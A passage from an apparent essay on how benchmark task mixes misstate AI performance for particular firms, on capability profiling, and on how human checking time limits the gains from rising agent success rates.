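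The economist Joshua Gans has a model of the problem this creates for buyers. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, starts from the fact that a benchmark has one mix of tasks and each organisation has its own. In simplified form:

failure rate in use − failure rate on the benchmark = Σ (wᵢ − bᵢ) × fᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is how often the system fails at task type *i*, *w*ᵢ is that type's share of the organisation's work, and *b*ᵢ is its share of the benchmark. The sum is positive when the tasks the system fails at most often make up a larger share of the organisation's work than of the benchmark. In the following invented example, two firms use the same system.

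| Type of task | Failure rate | Share of benchmark | Share at firm A | Share at firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | 2% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Drafting letters | 4% | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Checking accounts | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Designing presentations | 40% | 25% | 60% | 5% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **14%** | **26.6%** | **5.7%** |

A rival system that failed at 12% of every kind of task would score slightly better on the benchmark. It would be much better for firm A but about twice as bad for firm B. If the original system's developer halved its failure rate for presentations, its success rate would rise by 12 percentage points at firm A, one at firm B and five on the benchmark.

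The mix of tasks would make no difference for a system that performed equally well on all of them, so the problem comes entirely from jaggedness. The error is systematic, so a company that knows its own mix of work can predict whether a benchmark score will be too high or too low for that work. Gans therefore recommends that developers publish results by type of task.

A list of task types is less useful for work that nobody has tested. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) instead tried to measure 18 underlying abilities, such as working memory and understanding other people's beliefs. They compare this to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, which predicts far more than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees how important each ability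 was to their work.

The six systems differed less from one another than the abilities within each system did. If that is generally true, choosing the right tasks for AI matters more than choosing the right model, although the 17-point gap at Epoch is a reason for doubt. The method produces a weighted average, and Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether a system reaches the minimum level a task requires. A system could therefore get a good suitability score for a job while lacking an ability the job requires. The researchers recommend using the scores to decide what to try first, then running a trial.

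### Organisations and rising success rates

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the abilities of models. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

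Ho wrote in February that models had already matched human experts on GDPval but that the economic effects were still muted. This is good evidence that organisations were slow to adopt AI only if GDPval measured what employers need. At about the same time, the best agents were completing less than 5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which suggests that much of the delay was due to the models' limitations.

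The main reply to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan is that success rates on real work are now rising fast. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate on its own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between mid-2026 and November. If success rates keep rising this fast for another year, the present list of failures will be a poor guide to what AI can do.

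There are reasons to be cautious about extrapolating the trend. Naam found that the length of task agents could handle inside OpenAI was growing more slowly than benchmarks implied. The gains are also uneven. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. It adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

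Both sides could be right, because people have to check the AI's work. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, checking an AI's attempt takes two, and the person has to do the project from scratch whenever the attempt fails. The average time per project is then 2 + 10 × (1 − *p*) hours, where *p* is the AI's success rate. At Fable 5's 16%, a project takes 10.4 hours, which is longer than it takes without AI. At Fable 5.2's 41% it takes 7.9 hours, and at 90% it would take three.

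In this example, raising the success rate from 2% to 16% has no useful effect, but the next rise of the same size begins to save time. Capability is the main limit at that stage. At a 90% success rate, checking takes two of the remaining three hours, and a better model can't remove that time by itself. Somebody has to decide which work no longer needs a check and who is responsible when it goes wrong. Mollick had already reached this point with his research paper, which he spent less than an hour on and whose results no person has fully checked.

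To find out how much organisations slow the adoption of AI, researchers could measure how long employers take to hand over tasks that models already do to an employer's standard. The few known cases were quick. Epoch began automating its basic charts within months, and the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. But both organisations study or build AI, so a hospital or a tax office would be a much better test.
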